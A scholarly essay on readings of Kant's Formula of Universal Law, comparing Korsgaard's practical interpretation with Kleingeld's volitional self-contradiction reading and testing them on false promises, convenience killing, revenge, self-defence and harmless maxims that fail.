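Even so, an instinct can have a function and still produce the opposite result in certain conditions. Fever helps the body fight infection but sometimes kills the patient, and the laws of nature behind both effects contain no contradiction. Paton needs the stronger claim that self-love always serves life. Most readers since Darwin would deny that nature is so neatly arranged, and would therefore have no reason to accept that claim.

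Korsgaard's objection works even if nature is arranged that way. The man who wants to die can admit that nature gave him self-love to keep him alive, yet not share that purpose. His maxim then conflicts with nature's purpose, but there is no contradiction in his will, and Korsgaard thinks Kant has to find one there.

Stapleford's reply that Korsgaard mistakes the role of natural purposes is most plausible at the first stage of the test. If the purposes are part of the nature the man has to imagine, he doesn't need to share them, only to notice that his maxim doesn't fit into that nature as a law. This matches Kant's description of the stage, which says that the maxim cannot be *thought* as a law and doesn't yet mention what anyone wills. But Korsgaard's objection applies again when the man asks why he should test his maxim against a nature with those purposes. Telling him that Kant thought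 of nature that way explains Kant's view without giving him a reason to use it.

Furner tries to combine the readings. On his account, everyone in the imagined world who meets the maxim's condition must be able to perform the action and achieve its end. They must also regard the maxim as an indispensable part of their moral lives, and their endowments as suited to a life that includes it. People in that world who hold the suicide maxim must therefore keep whatever they need to act on it, including the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, by which they recognize that life has become unbearable. But suicide destroys this capacity, so they would have to both preserve and destroy it.

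Kahn thinks this contradiction is an illusion, and he seems to be right. A person who wants to cut suffering short needs the capacity to feel pain only until he acts. Kahn also points out that Kant says nothing in this passage about necessary means and only states what self-love is for.

### Willing two things at once

Kant's formula requires us to act on a maxim through which we can *simultaneously* (in German, *zugleich*) will that it become a universal law. Kleingeld shows that this word appears in the principal statement of the moral law in each of Kant's three main works on ethics. Hegel, Mill, Derek Parfit and most recent Kant scholars omit it from their paraphrases and take the formula to mean that one must be able to will one's maxim as a universal law. On Kleingeld's volitional self-contradiction reading, one must be able to will the maxim as one's own principle of action and, at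 the same time, as a universal law.

Kant remarks in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the same man can be young and can be old, but not simultaneously. Similarly, someone might will a maxim for himself on one occasion and as a law on another without ever running into a conflict. On Kleingeld's reading, the formula requires him to consider both at once.

She draws further evidence from notes Kant made around 1764–65, two decades before the *Groundwork*, when he was reading Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Rousseau had written of a contradiction between a person's particular will and the general will. Kant, using theft as his example, wrote that he wills something from a private perspective and rejects it from a public one. This conflict is between two standpoints of one will. She finds the same idea in the *Groundwork* passage about the exceptions people make for themselves, where Kant says that "in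 every case" reason alone would find a contradiction in our own will.

The word is absent from Kant's first statement of the law-of-nature version, the one he applies to the four examples, and this counts against putting so much weight on it. Kleingeld notes that he includes it when he restates that version later. She also suggests that he could leave it out when speaking of "the maxim of your action", because someone who already has a maxim is already willing it. That is possible, but a word Kant could drop just before his examples is weak evidence by itself. The passage about a contradiction in our own will is better evidence, since its phrase "in every case" covers the false promise too.

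Her model for the contradiction is willing that I eat chocolate while willing that nobody eats chocolate. The second wish includes me, so I am willing something and willing its opposite. For the false promise, the argument goes like this:

1. The borrower wills to get money by a false promise.
2. He also supposes himself to will that his maxim be a universal law, and a publicly known one.
3. Under that law nobody can get money by a false promise.
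4. Someone who knows that one thing necessarily and immediately brings about another wills the second in willing the first.
5. So he wills that he get money by a false promise and that nobody does.

The argument needs the fourth step or a premise like it, because otherwise the borrower could will the law and merely put up with its effect on him. Many philosophers hold that people do not will everything they foresee, so that a surgeon who knows an operation will leave a scar does not will the scar. Kleingeld limits the premise to necessary and immediate results, and leaves open whether Kant thought willing something means willing everything it logically implies.

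Kleingeld claims that her reading needs only the ordinary notion of a contradiction. On her understanding of Korsgaard, the contradiction lies within a single act of will, in which a person wills the frustration of his own end, and Korsgaard needs a special practical sense of "contradiction" to describe it. Walschots (2023), in *The Volition Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, supports Kleingeld up to a point. He distinguishes a logical contradiction, which concerns truth or belief, from a volitional one, which concerns what someone wills. Since Kant identifies the will with practical reason, the will is subject to norms of consistency, just as belief is. Walschots says that a person can will two opposite things but cannot do so rationally.

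### The ordinary egoist

In 2017 Kleingeld proposed that the man who refuses to help others has the maxim of never helping people in need, but wanting their help whenever he needs it for his own ends. Kant says this man wishes for help, and by "wish" Kant can mean a desire that is not currently leading to action, so the man can have this wish even while he is doing well. He can conceive of a world in which everyone has this maxim, where people would still want help but never get any. But he cannot will to act on his maxim, which includes wanting help, and at the same time will a world where nobody gives it.

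In Kleingeld's version, the contradiction comes from the maxim itself. She presents this as an advantage over Korsgaard, who reaches the same verdict only by appealing to a purpose that every rational will has.

She also addressed the worry that this would condemn competition, since anyone trying to win a game puts their own interests ahead of an opponent's. A player does so within rules and with the opponent's consent, and can will that all the other players try to win too. Many games would be impossible if they didn't. Kant praised games as peaceful battles, and the man he described as despising himself after a game did so because he had cheated.

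### Where the test takes place

Jens Timmermann responded in *A tale of two conflicts* (2018). He agrees that "simultaneously" deserves more attention, but he holds that the agent must be understood as part of the universalised world, so the contradiction has to appear in that world. He thinks the practical reading survives largely intact and that Kleingeld has found a separate conflict, in the will of a person who acts immorally.

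In her 2021 reply, Kleingeld agrees that the agent belongs to the imagined world but denies that he has to judge from inside it. Kant addresses the formula to the person reflecting here and now, and in all four examples that person draws the conclusion. She also gives two arguments that moving the question into the imagined world makes no sense. If a maxim cannot be thought as a law, there is no such world for the agent to enter. If it can, it is already a law there, so his imagined self can hardly ask whether it might *become* one.

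Her point about the examples is better than the argument that there is no world to enter. Kant does describe the world of universal false promising, including the lenders' laughter. A false promise cannot succeed in that world, but a person can still imagine himself there, making one to a lender and failing. For the borrower, at least, the verdict is the same whether he considers the question from outside the imagined world or from inside it, because either way he has to work out whether his lie would get him the money.

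Timmermann thinks people first form maxims by prudent reasoning about means and ends, and only then ask whether pure reason endorses them. On his account, the contradiction arises because the will in the universalised world is still committed to the maxim, the only commitment it started with, but is also committed against it, since the maxim no longer serves the agent's interests. Kleingeld objects that this doesn't fit the man who is indifferent to others, because he can remain just as indifferent when everyone else is indifferent to him.

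Kleingeld denies that an immoral agent's will contains the contradiction she describes. A man who lives by false promises does not will that everyone make them, so the contradiction arises only when he asks whether he could will the same principle for himself and everyone else. Lo Re, another of her critics, also asked whether the disharmony in an immoral will is a contradiction, and Kleingeld gave the same answer. Such a man is troubled instead by a bad conscience, which for Kant is the awareness of having broken a law.

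Kleingeld and her ally Walschots disagree slightly here. She argues that no actual will could contain the contradiction, partly because nobody can will an impermissible maxim as a law. Walschots says that people can, though they ought not to. Kant uses the word "impossible", but he is describing what a rational will can do, so both may be right.

### Whether the second contradiction is superfluous

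If we cannot conceive of a maxim as a universal law, we cannot will it as one, and this seems enough to condemn it. Kahn argues that Kleingeld's own reasoning makes the second contradiction redundant. She assumes that if we cannot will a maxim as a law, we cannot will the maxim and simultaneously will it as a law. But then the word "simultaneously", on which she built her reading, adds nothing. Timmons repeats the objection. Walschots and Lo Re say, more cautiously, that the contradiction in conception seems to be the one that matters.

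Walschots also asks why trying to will an incoherent law would involve willing that *nobody* acts on the maxim, as Kleingeld's account requires. The person's first mistake is trying to will such a law, and any conflict with his own maxim is secondary. It isn't obvious that there is a conflict at all, since failing to will an incoherent law is not the same as willing its opposite.

Kleingeld relies on her comparison with the learner driver who cannot start the engine. She grants that nobody has to work out the volitional contradiction to see that the borrower's maxim fails to meet the formula's demand. But she claims that the failure consists in the borrower being willing to act on his maxim while willing a world in which acting on it is impossible.

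The comparison explains how a single test can have two points of failure. It doesn't show that the volitional contradiction adds anything to the first kind of failure, because an examiner who sees a learner stall can fail him without considering how he would have parked. Her reply to Walschots therefore has to rest on the fourth step of her argument, that willing the law includes willing its immediate consequences. Even that step works only if the borrower can form some idea of the law he is supposed to be willing.

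A remark in Kleingeld's 2017 paper is more important for anyone who hopes to run the test. She says that the thwarted purpose or the impossible action produces the contradiction rather than constituting it. Kahn infers that her reading must inherit whatever the logical and practical readings presuppose. This seems correct at the first stage, where someone has to establish that the borrower cannot act on his maxim in the universalised world. "Cannot act on it" might mean that he cannot promise or that he cannot get the money, and Kleingeld states the result both ways. The two meanings differ in the lecture hall case, because everyone with a blocked view can stand, but standing no longer gives them a better one. Her reading does not rule out the maxim unless the maxim includes getting the better view.

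### Whether the egoist's maxim is written to suit

Kleingeld's critics objected more strongly to the long maxim. Kahn notes that interpreters usually take the man's maxim to be simply never to help anyone. Kleingeld includes the man's wish for help in the maxim, and this wish produces the contradiction she wants. Korsgaard would not need essential purposes either if she used the same maxim, since universal refusal to help would thwart a wish the maxim contains. With the short maxim, Kleingeld seems to have no contradiction unless she too appeals to something every rational being wills.

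Walschots argues that Kleingeld already relies on at least one essential purpose, which makes her view closer to Korsgaard's than she admits. The egoist wants help because he wants to achieve his ends, and Kant says that every human being has happiness as an end by natural necessity. Timmons complained that Kleingeld's treatment of the egoist resembled the Golden Rule, since the egoist rejects for himself what he does to others. He also objected that it seemed to show only that willing a world in which everyone acted on the egoist's maxim would be imprudent. Kleingeld answers that she is testing a maxim, and that the maxim fails because two volitions conflict, whatever the egoist happens to prefer.

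She had acknowledged part of the problem in a footnote to her 2017 paper. Kant plainly thinks the short maxim is wrong, but it was not clear how that maxim could contradict itself. The 2017 account also gave no grounds for condemning a man who refuses both to give and to accept help.

In 2023 Kleingeld added a second way for the contradiction to arise. Like Korsgaard, she starts from the principle that a rational being who wills an end wills the means within its power. This holds only for finite beings, since whatever God wills becomes actual without any means. Kant adds that everyone has happiness as an overarching end, understood formally as the condition of a being whose ends have been realised. But human beings cannot predict what ends they will come to have, or therefore which skills or what help they will need. Kleingeld concludes that a finite rational being necessarily wills the means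 to its actual and possible future ends. By this she means that it wills to be able to pursue its ends, whatever they turn out to be, not that it wills particular means it can't yet identify.

This provides the missing half of the contradiction for both of Kant's later examples. The man who neglects his talents would have to will that everyone neglect theirs, while necessarily willing to have useful abilities. The man with the short maxim would have to will that nobody help anyone, while necessarily willing to get help if he needs it. Kleingeld finds this pattern in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant starts by claiming that everyone in need wishes for help, states the short maxim, and concludes that it "conflicts with itself" as a universal law. The long maxim contains the wish for help, while for the short one the wish comes from rational willing in general, but both maxims fail. The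 man who neither gives nor accepts help now fails too, because he sets himself ends and rejects means they may require.

The expanded reading is an improvement, and it answers the charge that the maxim was tailored to fit. But it needs a claim about what every finite rational being wills, whereas Kleingeld said in 2017 that her reading needed neither essential purposes nor a background account of human agency.

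### How far this is from Korsgaard

Korsgaard's main example of an essential purpose was the will's general effectiveness in pursuing its ends. This is very nearly the same as what, on Kleingeld's account, a finite being wills: to be able to realise its ends, whatever they are. Kleingeld insists that the two have different sources. Korsgaard introduced essential purposes to produce a contradiction, and Kleingeld thinks they are not found in Kant's texts. In Kleingeld's view, willing any end already includes willing the means, so willing the means is not a further purpose.

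If that derivation worked, it would supply what Korsgaard left undone when she called essential purposes a topic in its own right. But willing an end includes willing the means to that end, and it doesn't obviously include willing now the means to an end I may adopt only in ten years. Something has to connect my present self with the future self who will want those means, and the natural candidate is Kant's claim that everyone already wills their own happiness. Kleingeld says that her argument does not depend on the desire for happiness as such. Without that desire, though, a man who cares only about this afternoon's ends wills only the means to those ends. Relying on the desire for happiness would make Walschots's essential purpose central to the argument again.

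The critics also disagree about what Korsgaard said. Kleingeld reads her as denying that a practical contradiction is best described as willing and not willing an end, but Walschots, citing the same page, describes it in those words. If Walschots is right, the contrast between a special and an ordinary sense of "contradiction" mostly disappears.

Two differences remain in any case. The first is that Korsgaard requires every maxim to include a purpose and Kleingeld does not. Kant's own maxims often lack one, such as the maxim to let no insult go unavenged. The second concerns violence, which Kleingeld says her reading rules out at the second stage.

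Paola Romero raises a more general doubt in *From volitional self-contradiction to moral deliberation* (2023). She classes Kleingeld's and Timmons's readings as formal rather than reliant on a rich conception of rational agency, but questions whether Kleingeld's is free of assumptions about how people deliberate. She also doubts that a contradiction of this kind can turn into a moral judgement that moves anyone to act. Kleingeld accepts that the formula presupposes a conception of rationality. On motivation, she says that the pressure to do right comes from recognising the moral law as binding, and that encountering a contradiction would not be enough. Korsgaard was in much the same position with the borrower.

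Timmons gives volitional self-contradiction a more modest role. He suggests that it belongs to deliberation in general, where it puts pressure on people tempted to act against duty, and he identifies this pressure with conscience. The moral verdict would come separately, from his logical test. Kleingeld replies that such a constraint would have nothing to rule out, because a tempted person wants one rule for himself and another for everyone else, and these attitudes are not incoherent. And conscience, as Kant describes it, is already a moral capacity, an inner judge that holds a person's duty before him.

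The table sets the readings beside Korsgaard's, with Kleingeld's original and expanded versions on separate rows because they do not presuppose the same things.

| Reading | Where the contradiction lies | What it presupposes | Must the maxim state a purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | Between the maxim as a law and the agent's purpose, or an essential purpose at the second stage | A rational person wills the means to his ends; some purposes belong to every will | Yes |
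| Logical | Inside the universalised world, where the law has people do what nobody there can do | The action depends on a practice that universal adoption would end; egoism needs a further premise | No |
| Teleological | Between the maxim as a law and the purposes of nature | Instincts and practices have natural purposes | No, but it must state the motive if the argument turns on an instinct |
| Volitional, 2017 | Between willing the maxim for oneself and willing it as a law | Willing a law includes willing its necessary and immediate results | No, though the egoist's maxim must include his wish for help |
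| Volitional, 2023 addition | Between willing the means to one's actual and possible ends and willing the maxim as a law | The same, and finite rational beings necessarily will those means | No |

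## Killing and other violence

Violence is the hardest case for any reading on which a wrongdoer's action or plan has to break down in the universalised world. False promises stop working once everyone makes them, because lenders stop believing borrowers. But if everyone killed whoever was in their way, killing would still work, because the victims would still die, even though such a world would be terrible to live in.

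Korsgaard explains the difference by distinguishing conventional actions from natural ones. A conventional action, such as promising, is possible only because people maintain a practice. Following John Rawls, she understands a practice as a set of rules that people generally acknowledge and follow. A natural action, such as killing, depends only on the laws of nature, so misuse cannot make it impossible.

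Stealing is a borderline case for Korsgaard. Property is a practice, but it is hard to imagine an economy in which nobody had even temporary use of particular things, as an employee has the use of an office desk. She thinks the thief's maxim fails because he wants the thing to be his, available whenever he wants it, and he couldn't count on that if everyone took what they wanted. The philosopher Barbara Herman suggested to her that a society without anything like promises may be just as hard to imagine, which would make promising borderline too.

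### Dietrichson's infant

Dietrichson, who defended the logical reading, imagined a woman whose maxim is to do everything in her power to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds, and pointed out that every mother could conceivably follow this rule. Korsgaard replies that this is not a proper maxim, because the test is about reasons and a baby's weight is not even on the face of it a reason to kill it. But she gives another maxim that raises the same difficulty, which is to kill children who cry at night more than average in order to get enough sleep. All parents could act on this maxim, and doing so would get them enough sleep.

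Dietrichson's solution was that the mother's maxim fails at the second stage, as a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard thinks this gives the wrong kind of duty, because the duty not to kill a child is plainly not a wide one.

Kant's later classification of duties doesn't make the solution work. *The Metaphysics of Morals* includes some perfect duties among the duties of virtue, and one might try to derive these at the second stage, from ends that nobody may act against. But duties of virtue are not enforceable, because no law can make a person hold an end. A mother who murders her child fails to value the child as she should, and to that extent lacks a virtue, but she also commits an injustice, which other people may prevent by force. Korsgaard concludes that the maxim ought to fail at the first stage.

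### Being secure in what one gains

Korsgaard's main example is a candidate who is second in line for a job and considers murdering the rival ahead of him. If his purpose were only the rival's death, universal adoption of his maxim would not frustrate it, so she takes his purpose to be getting the job. If murder were the standard way to get a job, anyone who wanted this one, or any he held later, would kill him for it.

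Her test does not allow adding a purpose that the maxim doesn't mention, and staying alive may look like such a purpose. She answers that staying alive is a necessary condition of having the job.

Korsgaard admits that this sounds silly, but she thinks the point behind it is sound. She finds it in *Utilitarianism*, where Mill wrote that nothing beyond the passing moment could be worth anything to us if whoever was stronger could take it away the next instant. Korsgaard infers that to want something is to want to be secure in having it. If everyone used violence to get what they wanted, no one would be secure, so violence would defeat the purpose of anyone who used it to gain something. Kant argued for property rights in much the same way, saying that people need secure possession of certain goods to use them.

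Whether the argument works for the job depends on details the example leaves open. Suppose the candidate's maxim is to kill the front-runner whenever he is second in line. If there are three candidates, the second kills the first and moves to the front, and the third, who is now second, kills him. If there are only two, the second kills the first and gets the job, since nobody is now second in line to act on the maxim. Korsgaard avoids this problem by supposing that people would also kill to take jobs that others already hold, but that rule is wider than one that covers only rival candidates. Anyone who writes the argument as a machine-readable proof, as researchers have since done, has to choose between the two rules.

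The security argument also works only for goods that have to last. In *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, an essay on killing for convenience, Kleingeld (2018) doubts that secure possession is always part of a murderer's purpose. A starving man who kills someone for a loaf of bread has what he wanted as soon as he has eaten it. Mill's sentence allows for this case, since it makes an exception for momentary gratification.

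The argument can also condemn too much. Suppose a woman's maxim is to win jobs by showing employers that she can do them better than the people who hold them. If everyone did this, she would be insecure in any job she won. So if wanting a job includes wanting to be secure in it, her maxim fails along with the murderer's. Korsgaard could reply that she means security against violence, because the dead can't hold jobs. But people who have lost their jobs to a better worker don't hold them either. Korsgaard would need another reason to count only the threat of violence, and the obvious one is that violence is wrong.

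### What violence depends on

Korsgaard has another argument about killing a rival for a job, which assumes only that the killer wants the job. The laws of nature ensure that the rival dies, but the killer gets the job only if the employer responds by appointing the next candidate. If people regularly murdered their way into jobs, the best candidates would not get them, and employers would change how they chose, perhaps by keeping the candidates' names secret. Murder therefore could not be the normal way of getting a job, just as cheating could not be the normal way of getting into a school.

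This version also covers a killer who doesn't care how long he keeps the job, but it covers only violence that works through an institution. Richard McCarty, in About the Groundwork's *The Contradictions*, objects that Korsgaard turns a natural action into a conventional one by bringing in employment. If the maxim is to kill anyone who has some natural object I want, he says, universal adoption produces neither a logical nor a practical contradiction. He is right that there may be no institution to change, as when one man kills another in a forest for his berries. But the security argument might still apply if the killer wants something he has to keep, such as a cave for the winter, so McCarty's conclusion is a little too sweeping.

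Another weakness is that the argument condemns murder for the same reason it condemns bribing the employer, namely that a method of selection that everyone corrupted would not last. This is a fair account of what is wrong with a bribe, but it leaves out what murder does to the victim.

Neither argument covers the mother who kills her child in order to sleep, and Korsgaard does not return to the case. Other parents who do the same are no threat to the mother, and her plan doesn't depend on any institution that would change in response. In such a world her own parents could have killed her, but she has survived, and all she wants now is sleep.

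### Whom the killer wrongs

Even when these arguments give the right verdict, they may give it for the wrong reason. Herman holds that a good account of the test should reveal what makes an action wrong, and she regards murder as a useful check because people already know what is wrong with it. Wilson applies this standard in *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics*, objecting that what makes killing wrong does not seem to be the unfairness of killing while everyone else refrains.

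Korsgaard has since made a similar criticism of the security argument. In *Mill, Kant, Griffiths, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime* (2021), she discusses the murder of an old pawnbroker in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. Griffiths suggests that the murderer's broader purpose is to make people happier by removing someone who harms them. If everyone killed those they considered harmful, people would fear being considered harmful themselves and would not be happier. Korsgaard observes that this is very close to the argument utilitarians give when critics accuse them of having to approve of such murders. The argument explains how a principle of killing harmful people wrongs everyone collectively, but not how the murderer wrongs the old woman in particular.

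She thinks Kant has a better argument in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where he says that everyone has an innate right to freedom, including a right against physical coercion. She does not think the formula of humanity settles the matter just by forbidding people to treat others merely as means, because a driver in a hurry who runs over a pedestrian is not using the pedestrian as a tool. The driver is failing to treat him as an obstacle, and it still has to be explained why the pedestrian's value should have made the driver stop. She answers that valuing people involves respecting their choices and promoting their interests, so whatever others might gain from the old woman's death has no weight against the value her life has for her.

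### Revenge, hatred and suicide

In 1985 Korsgaard conceded that the practical reading has difficulty with killing for revenge or out of hatred. An avenger wants only his enemy's death. He has no lasting good to protect, and his success doesn't depend on an institution. Societies with blood feuds have come fairly close to making his maxim a law, and avengers there still killed their enemies.

In a note, Korsgaard rejects the argument that an avenger also wants to get away with his revenge, and so cannot will a world in which somebody would take revenge on him. We don't know that he wants to get away with it, and if he does, that is a separate end. Security was supposed to be a condition of having the job at all, but a man who is caught has still had his revenge. If the argument relied on his wish to escape, a killer who was willing to accept the consequences would be doing nothing wrong.

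She is right to stop there. Otherwise defenders of the reading could add a wish to survive to every violent maxim, and the test would forbid murder by cautious people but permit it by reckless ones.

Korsgaard also concedes that her reading cannot explain Kant's verdict on suicide. As McCarty says in *The Suicide Example*, it is hard to see why the man in Kant's example would mind if others in his position did the same. This concession matters more for interpreting Kant, who thought the maxim failed, than for finding a usable test. Many people would not want a test to condemn everyone who ends their life to escape suffering, though almost everyone would want it to condemn murder for revenge.

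Korsgaard suggests that the test is best suited to one kind of wrongdoing, the temptation to make an exception of oneself, as people do when they are selfish, mean or careless of others' rights. She thinks revenge and despair involve a "diseased purpose" rather than the selfish pursuit of an ordinary one. She compares them with cases in which other people have already introduced evil into the situation, where Kant's theory is also least plausible. She doesn't blame Kant for choosing selfishness as his model, since it is what tempts most people in everyday life. This explains his choice of examples, but Kant presented the formula as the supreme principle of morality, and missing murder is a serious failure in such a principle, however rare murder is.

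### Convenience killing and the latitude problem

Herman's version of the difficulty, which Kleingeld sets out in detail, concerns the more general maxim to "kill whenever that is necessary to get what I want". Herman thinks a world in which everyone acted on this maxim is conceivable, and remarks that "Hobbes described it in some detail". The maxim therefore passes the first stage, but she argues that it fails the second because anyone who wills anything must also will the necessary conditions of his continued agency, including that other people treat his existence as a limit on what they may do.

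The maxim of never helping others fails at this stage too. A policy of never helping is wrong, but it is permissible to decline to help on some occasions. Herman asks whether it follows that killing is also wrong as a policy but permissible on some occasions. Kleingeld calls this the latitude problem. Henry Allison thought it was enough to undermine the law-of-nature version of the formula, and Timmons reports that nearly all recent commentators agree that the test puts murder in the wrong class.

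Several philosophers have tried to put killing back among the strict prohibitions. O'Neill argued that not everyone can will the killer's maxim, since his victims can't. Kleingeld suggests that Herman could reply that everyone can will it if they consider it without knowing who will kill whom. Ted McNair argued that there is a contradiction in conception because two people may both need to kill the same third person, when only one of them can. But Kleingeld points out that they could do it together, and that if one has already done it, the other no longer needs to.

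Sven Nyholm appeals to the Formula of Humanity, which he takes to require people to preserve the humanity in each person. A world of convenience killing conflicts with that requirement, and Kant treats a failure to preserve humanity as a breach of strict duty. Andrews Reath redescribes the killing as an attempt to incapacitate or eliminate another person's agency. He argues that universalising such a maxim defeats the agent's unavoidable presupposition of his own autonomy. Kleingeld accepts that these arguments may show that Kant's ethics as a whole forbids convenience killing. But she objects that they rely on ideas found in neither the maxim nor the Formula of Universal Law, which leaves the impression that the formula cannot forbid such killing by itself. She also doubts Reath's description, because the killer may only want to move an obstacle, such as the body of someone in a coma.

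Herman's own solution, as Wilson recounts it, was to divide violence into two kinds. She held that coercive violence resembles deception because it tries to take over another person's will. If it were universal, people could not reliably act for reasons of their own, so it fails at the first stage. Other violence stops people from doing what they will without controlling what they will, so it fails only at the second stage. To make this classification less shocking, Herman also made the duty of beneficence more urgent by limiting it to the needs people must meet to act effectively at all.

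Wilson notes that if perfect duties still take priority, then, awkwardly, a gunman who threatens his victim to make him do something commits a more serious kind of wrong than one who simply shoots him. If they don't, it is unclear what the division is for. He proposes that a working body is as basic a condition of human agency as independence from other people's wills, so both kinds of violence violate perfect duties. This classification is more natural than Herman's, but it relies on a substantial account of what rational agency requires, which takes it some way from the question of whether a killer's plan would still work.

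### Kleingeld's answer

Kleingeld assumes that convenience killing passes the contradiction in conception test and fails only the contradiction in the will test, but she argues that it is still strictly forbidden.

1. The formula tells people to act *only* on maxims that they can simultaneously will as universal laws. It makes no exception for maxims that fail at the second stage.
2. The latitude that Kant allows concerns maxims that pass. Someone who has adopted the maxim of helping others may decide how, when and how much to help.
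3. "Not helping" can therefore mean two different things. A person may hold the maxim of helping and not act on it at the moment, because of some other duty. Or a person may act on a maxim of never helping.
4. Kant permits the former. He never permits anyone to act on a maxim of not helping, even occasionally.
5. Convenience killing is action on a maxim that fails, so it is never permissible.

Herman's inference goes wrong because it starts from the maxim of never helping, which fails the test, and then relies on a permission that belongs to people who adopt the opposite maxim. Kleingeld illustrates this with twins studying for their medical exams. Immanuela helps nobody all week, but would stop studying if an injured hiker came to the door. Her brother Vic would ignore the hiker, or kill her if the knocking annoyed him. Neither twin is helping anyone, but only Vic acts on a principle of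 not helping.

Her main evidence is a passage in *The Metaphysics of Morals* where Kant says that the latitude of a wide duty is "only the permission to limit one maxim of duty by the other". He adds that anyone who makes it a principle not to comply with such duties has a vice, which is worse than lacking a virtue.

Kleingeld also considers whether Herman could restate the problem using a good counterpart to the maxim of convenience killing, such as furthering the convenience of others. A person might sometimes set this maxim aside for another duty, and someone might die as a result. But that person would have acted from duty and would not have killed anyone to get what she wanted.

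The argument is convincing, and it doesn't depend on her strict view that only another duty can excuse a person from helping. If Hill is right that an imperfect duty requires only that people help sometimes and to some extent, then Immanuela may also stay home to take a nap. Her maxim of resting when she is tired passes the test, but Vic's maxim when he kills the hiker doesn't.

Kleingeld's account leaves Korsgaard's objection to Dietrichson partly unanswered. Kleingeld says that a convenience killer violates an imperfect duty, such as the duty to promote other people's happiness. She denies that this trivialises murder, because the killer is blameworthy for his maxim. But others may use force to stop a murderer but not to make a miser generous, and her account doesn't explain the difference. Kant has a separate principle for this in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which requires that actions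 be consistent with everyone's external freedom, and Korsgaard notes that he derives the duties of justice from it. If the formula has to show only that nobody may murder, and another principle explains why others may use force to prevent it, Dietrichson's solution looks better than Korsgaard allowed.

This could also help with Korsgaard's concession about revenge. Universal revenge doesn't thwart the avenger's own purpose, but it might thwart the will's general effectiveness, which she thought could be an essential purpose. A man whom anyone with a grudge may kill is in a poor position to achieve his ends. Korsgaard could therefore say that revenge fails at the second stage, if failing there is enough for a strict prohibition. She would then need to supply the account of essential purposes that she left for another occasion.

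### Using a few people to save more

In her 2023 paper, Kleingeld describes a maxim for which even that would not be enough, namely to use a smaller number of people, regardless of their consent, to save a greater number. If everyone acted on this maxim, people would push a heavy man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and surgeons would discreetly kill passers-by for their organs. More people would survive than otherwise, so everyone's acting on the maxim would further the agent's purpose.

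A defender of the practical reading might say that people would learn to avoid surgeons, so fewer patients would survive. Griffiths used fear this way in the case of the pawnbroker, where the purpose was to make people happier and fear itself makes them unhappy. In these cases the purpose is to save lives, so fear matters only if it leads to deaths. It might do so in hospitals, but it's hard to see how it would make any difference in the case of the man on the bridge.

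According to Kleingeld, essential purposes don't solve the problem either. An essential purpose would produce a contradiction only if the means to it were unavailable in the universalised world. But people in that world live longer and healthier lives on the whole, so there is no reason to think they would lack the means to pursue their ends.

She believes her own reading does rule the maxim out. A finite rational being that willed this maxim as a universal law would also will that others end its life whenever the maxim's conditions were met, whether or not it consented. Since it necessarily wills the means to its ends, it would will both to pursue those ends and to have others destroy the will that has them. She says the same of killing out of hatred and of killing people who disturb one's sleep.

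Kleingeld's objection to Korsgaard can also be used against this argument. A person who doesn't know whether he will be the man on the bridge or one of the five on the track has a better chance of living to achieve his ends if the maxim is a law. If willing the means to his ends requires only that he improve his overall prospects, he can will the law without contradiction. Kleingeld must therefore mean that nobody can rationally will a law that permits others to kill him without his consent, however much safer it makes him overall.

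### Self-defence

The stricter interpretation may also rule out permissible force. Suppose a woman's maxim is to kill an attacker when that is the only way to save her own life. If it were a universal law, other people would kill her, without asking for her consent, whenever she attacked them and they had no other way to survive. Kleingeld does not discuss this case, but her reasoning implies that the woman would be willing the annihilation of her own will under the conditions in the maxim, and so self-defence would be wrong.

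The practical reading easily permits the woman to kill her attacker. She wants to survive the attack, and she still can if everyone who is attacked fights back. But her maxim, like the avenger's, passes because the killing would still achieve its purpose.

Kleingeld could say that the two laws threaten people in different ways. A surgeon who needs organs may kill anyone, whatever they have done. Someone acting in self-defence kills only attackers, so people can almost always avoid that danger by not attacking anyone. Kleingeld might therefore count only dangers that people cannot avoid by their own conduct. Her argument would then permit self-defence, but it would also permit revenge, because people can avoid revenge by not wronging anyone.

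| Maxim | Any law that permits killing me without my consent counts against it | Only dangers I cannot avoid by my conduct count |
|---|---|---|
| Kill out of hatred | Fails | Fails |
| Kill a few people to save more | Fails | Fails |
| Kill in revenge for a wrong | Fails | Passes |
| Kill an attacker to save one's own life | Fails | Passes |
| Kill one's crying infant to get enough sleep | Passes | Passes |

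The infant's case passes both because a mother who kills only infants can will her maxim as a law without willing her own death. Kleingeld's own example, killing those who disturb one's sleep, is wider than Korsgaard's and would also endanger adults, such as those who snore. In a note on the duty to help others, Kleingeld remarks that Kant seems to imagine universalised worlds containing only adults, since small children would not survive if nobody ever helped anyone.

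The most natural way to separate self-defence from revenge is to say that an attacker has no right to attack, while a man who once did wrong has not lost his right to live. This is probably true, and Kant's account of the innate right to freedom may support it. But if Kleingeld relied on it, she would be adding something to the Formula of Universal Law, and she objected that Nyholm and Reath could condemn convenience killing only by doing the same.

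## Harmless maxims that fail and wrong maxims that pass

The practical test also gives doubtful verdicts in cases that don't involve violence. As Korsgaard says, it picks out actions that work only because they are exceptional. Many harmless plans fit that description and so fail the test, while some kinds of cheating and complicity pass because they don't fit it.

### Plans that need other people to plan differently

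Suppose a man hates waiting for a tennis court and has noticed that the courts in his town are empty at seven on Sunday mornings. His maxim is to go at that hour to get a court straight away. If this were the standard procedure, everyone who wanted a court straight away would arrive at seven on Sunday, and most of them, probably including him, would have to wait. His action would no longer achieve his purpose, so the maxim fails. Because it fails at the first stage, as the false promise does, he would have a perfect duty to stay away from the courts at that hour.

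Derek Parfit used an example of this kind against Korsgaard in a 2008 draft of *On What Matters*, which Banham describes in *Parfit and Kant on Universal Laws (III)* (2012). Earlier examples include the maxim of buying clockwork trains and never selling them, in O'Neill's *Acting on Principle*. In *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), Parfit added buying only second-hand books and used Barbara Herman's example of giving surprise parties. McCarty's *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) mentions a plan to withdraw all one's savings on 15 April.

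The maxim of buying toy trains but never selling them is less of a problem for the practical reading than it seems. If everybody acted on it, there would be no trains to buy. But Korsgaard's second step extends the action only to people who share the agent's purpose. If the purpose is to build up a collection, only collectors refuse to sell, and toyshops keep selling trains.

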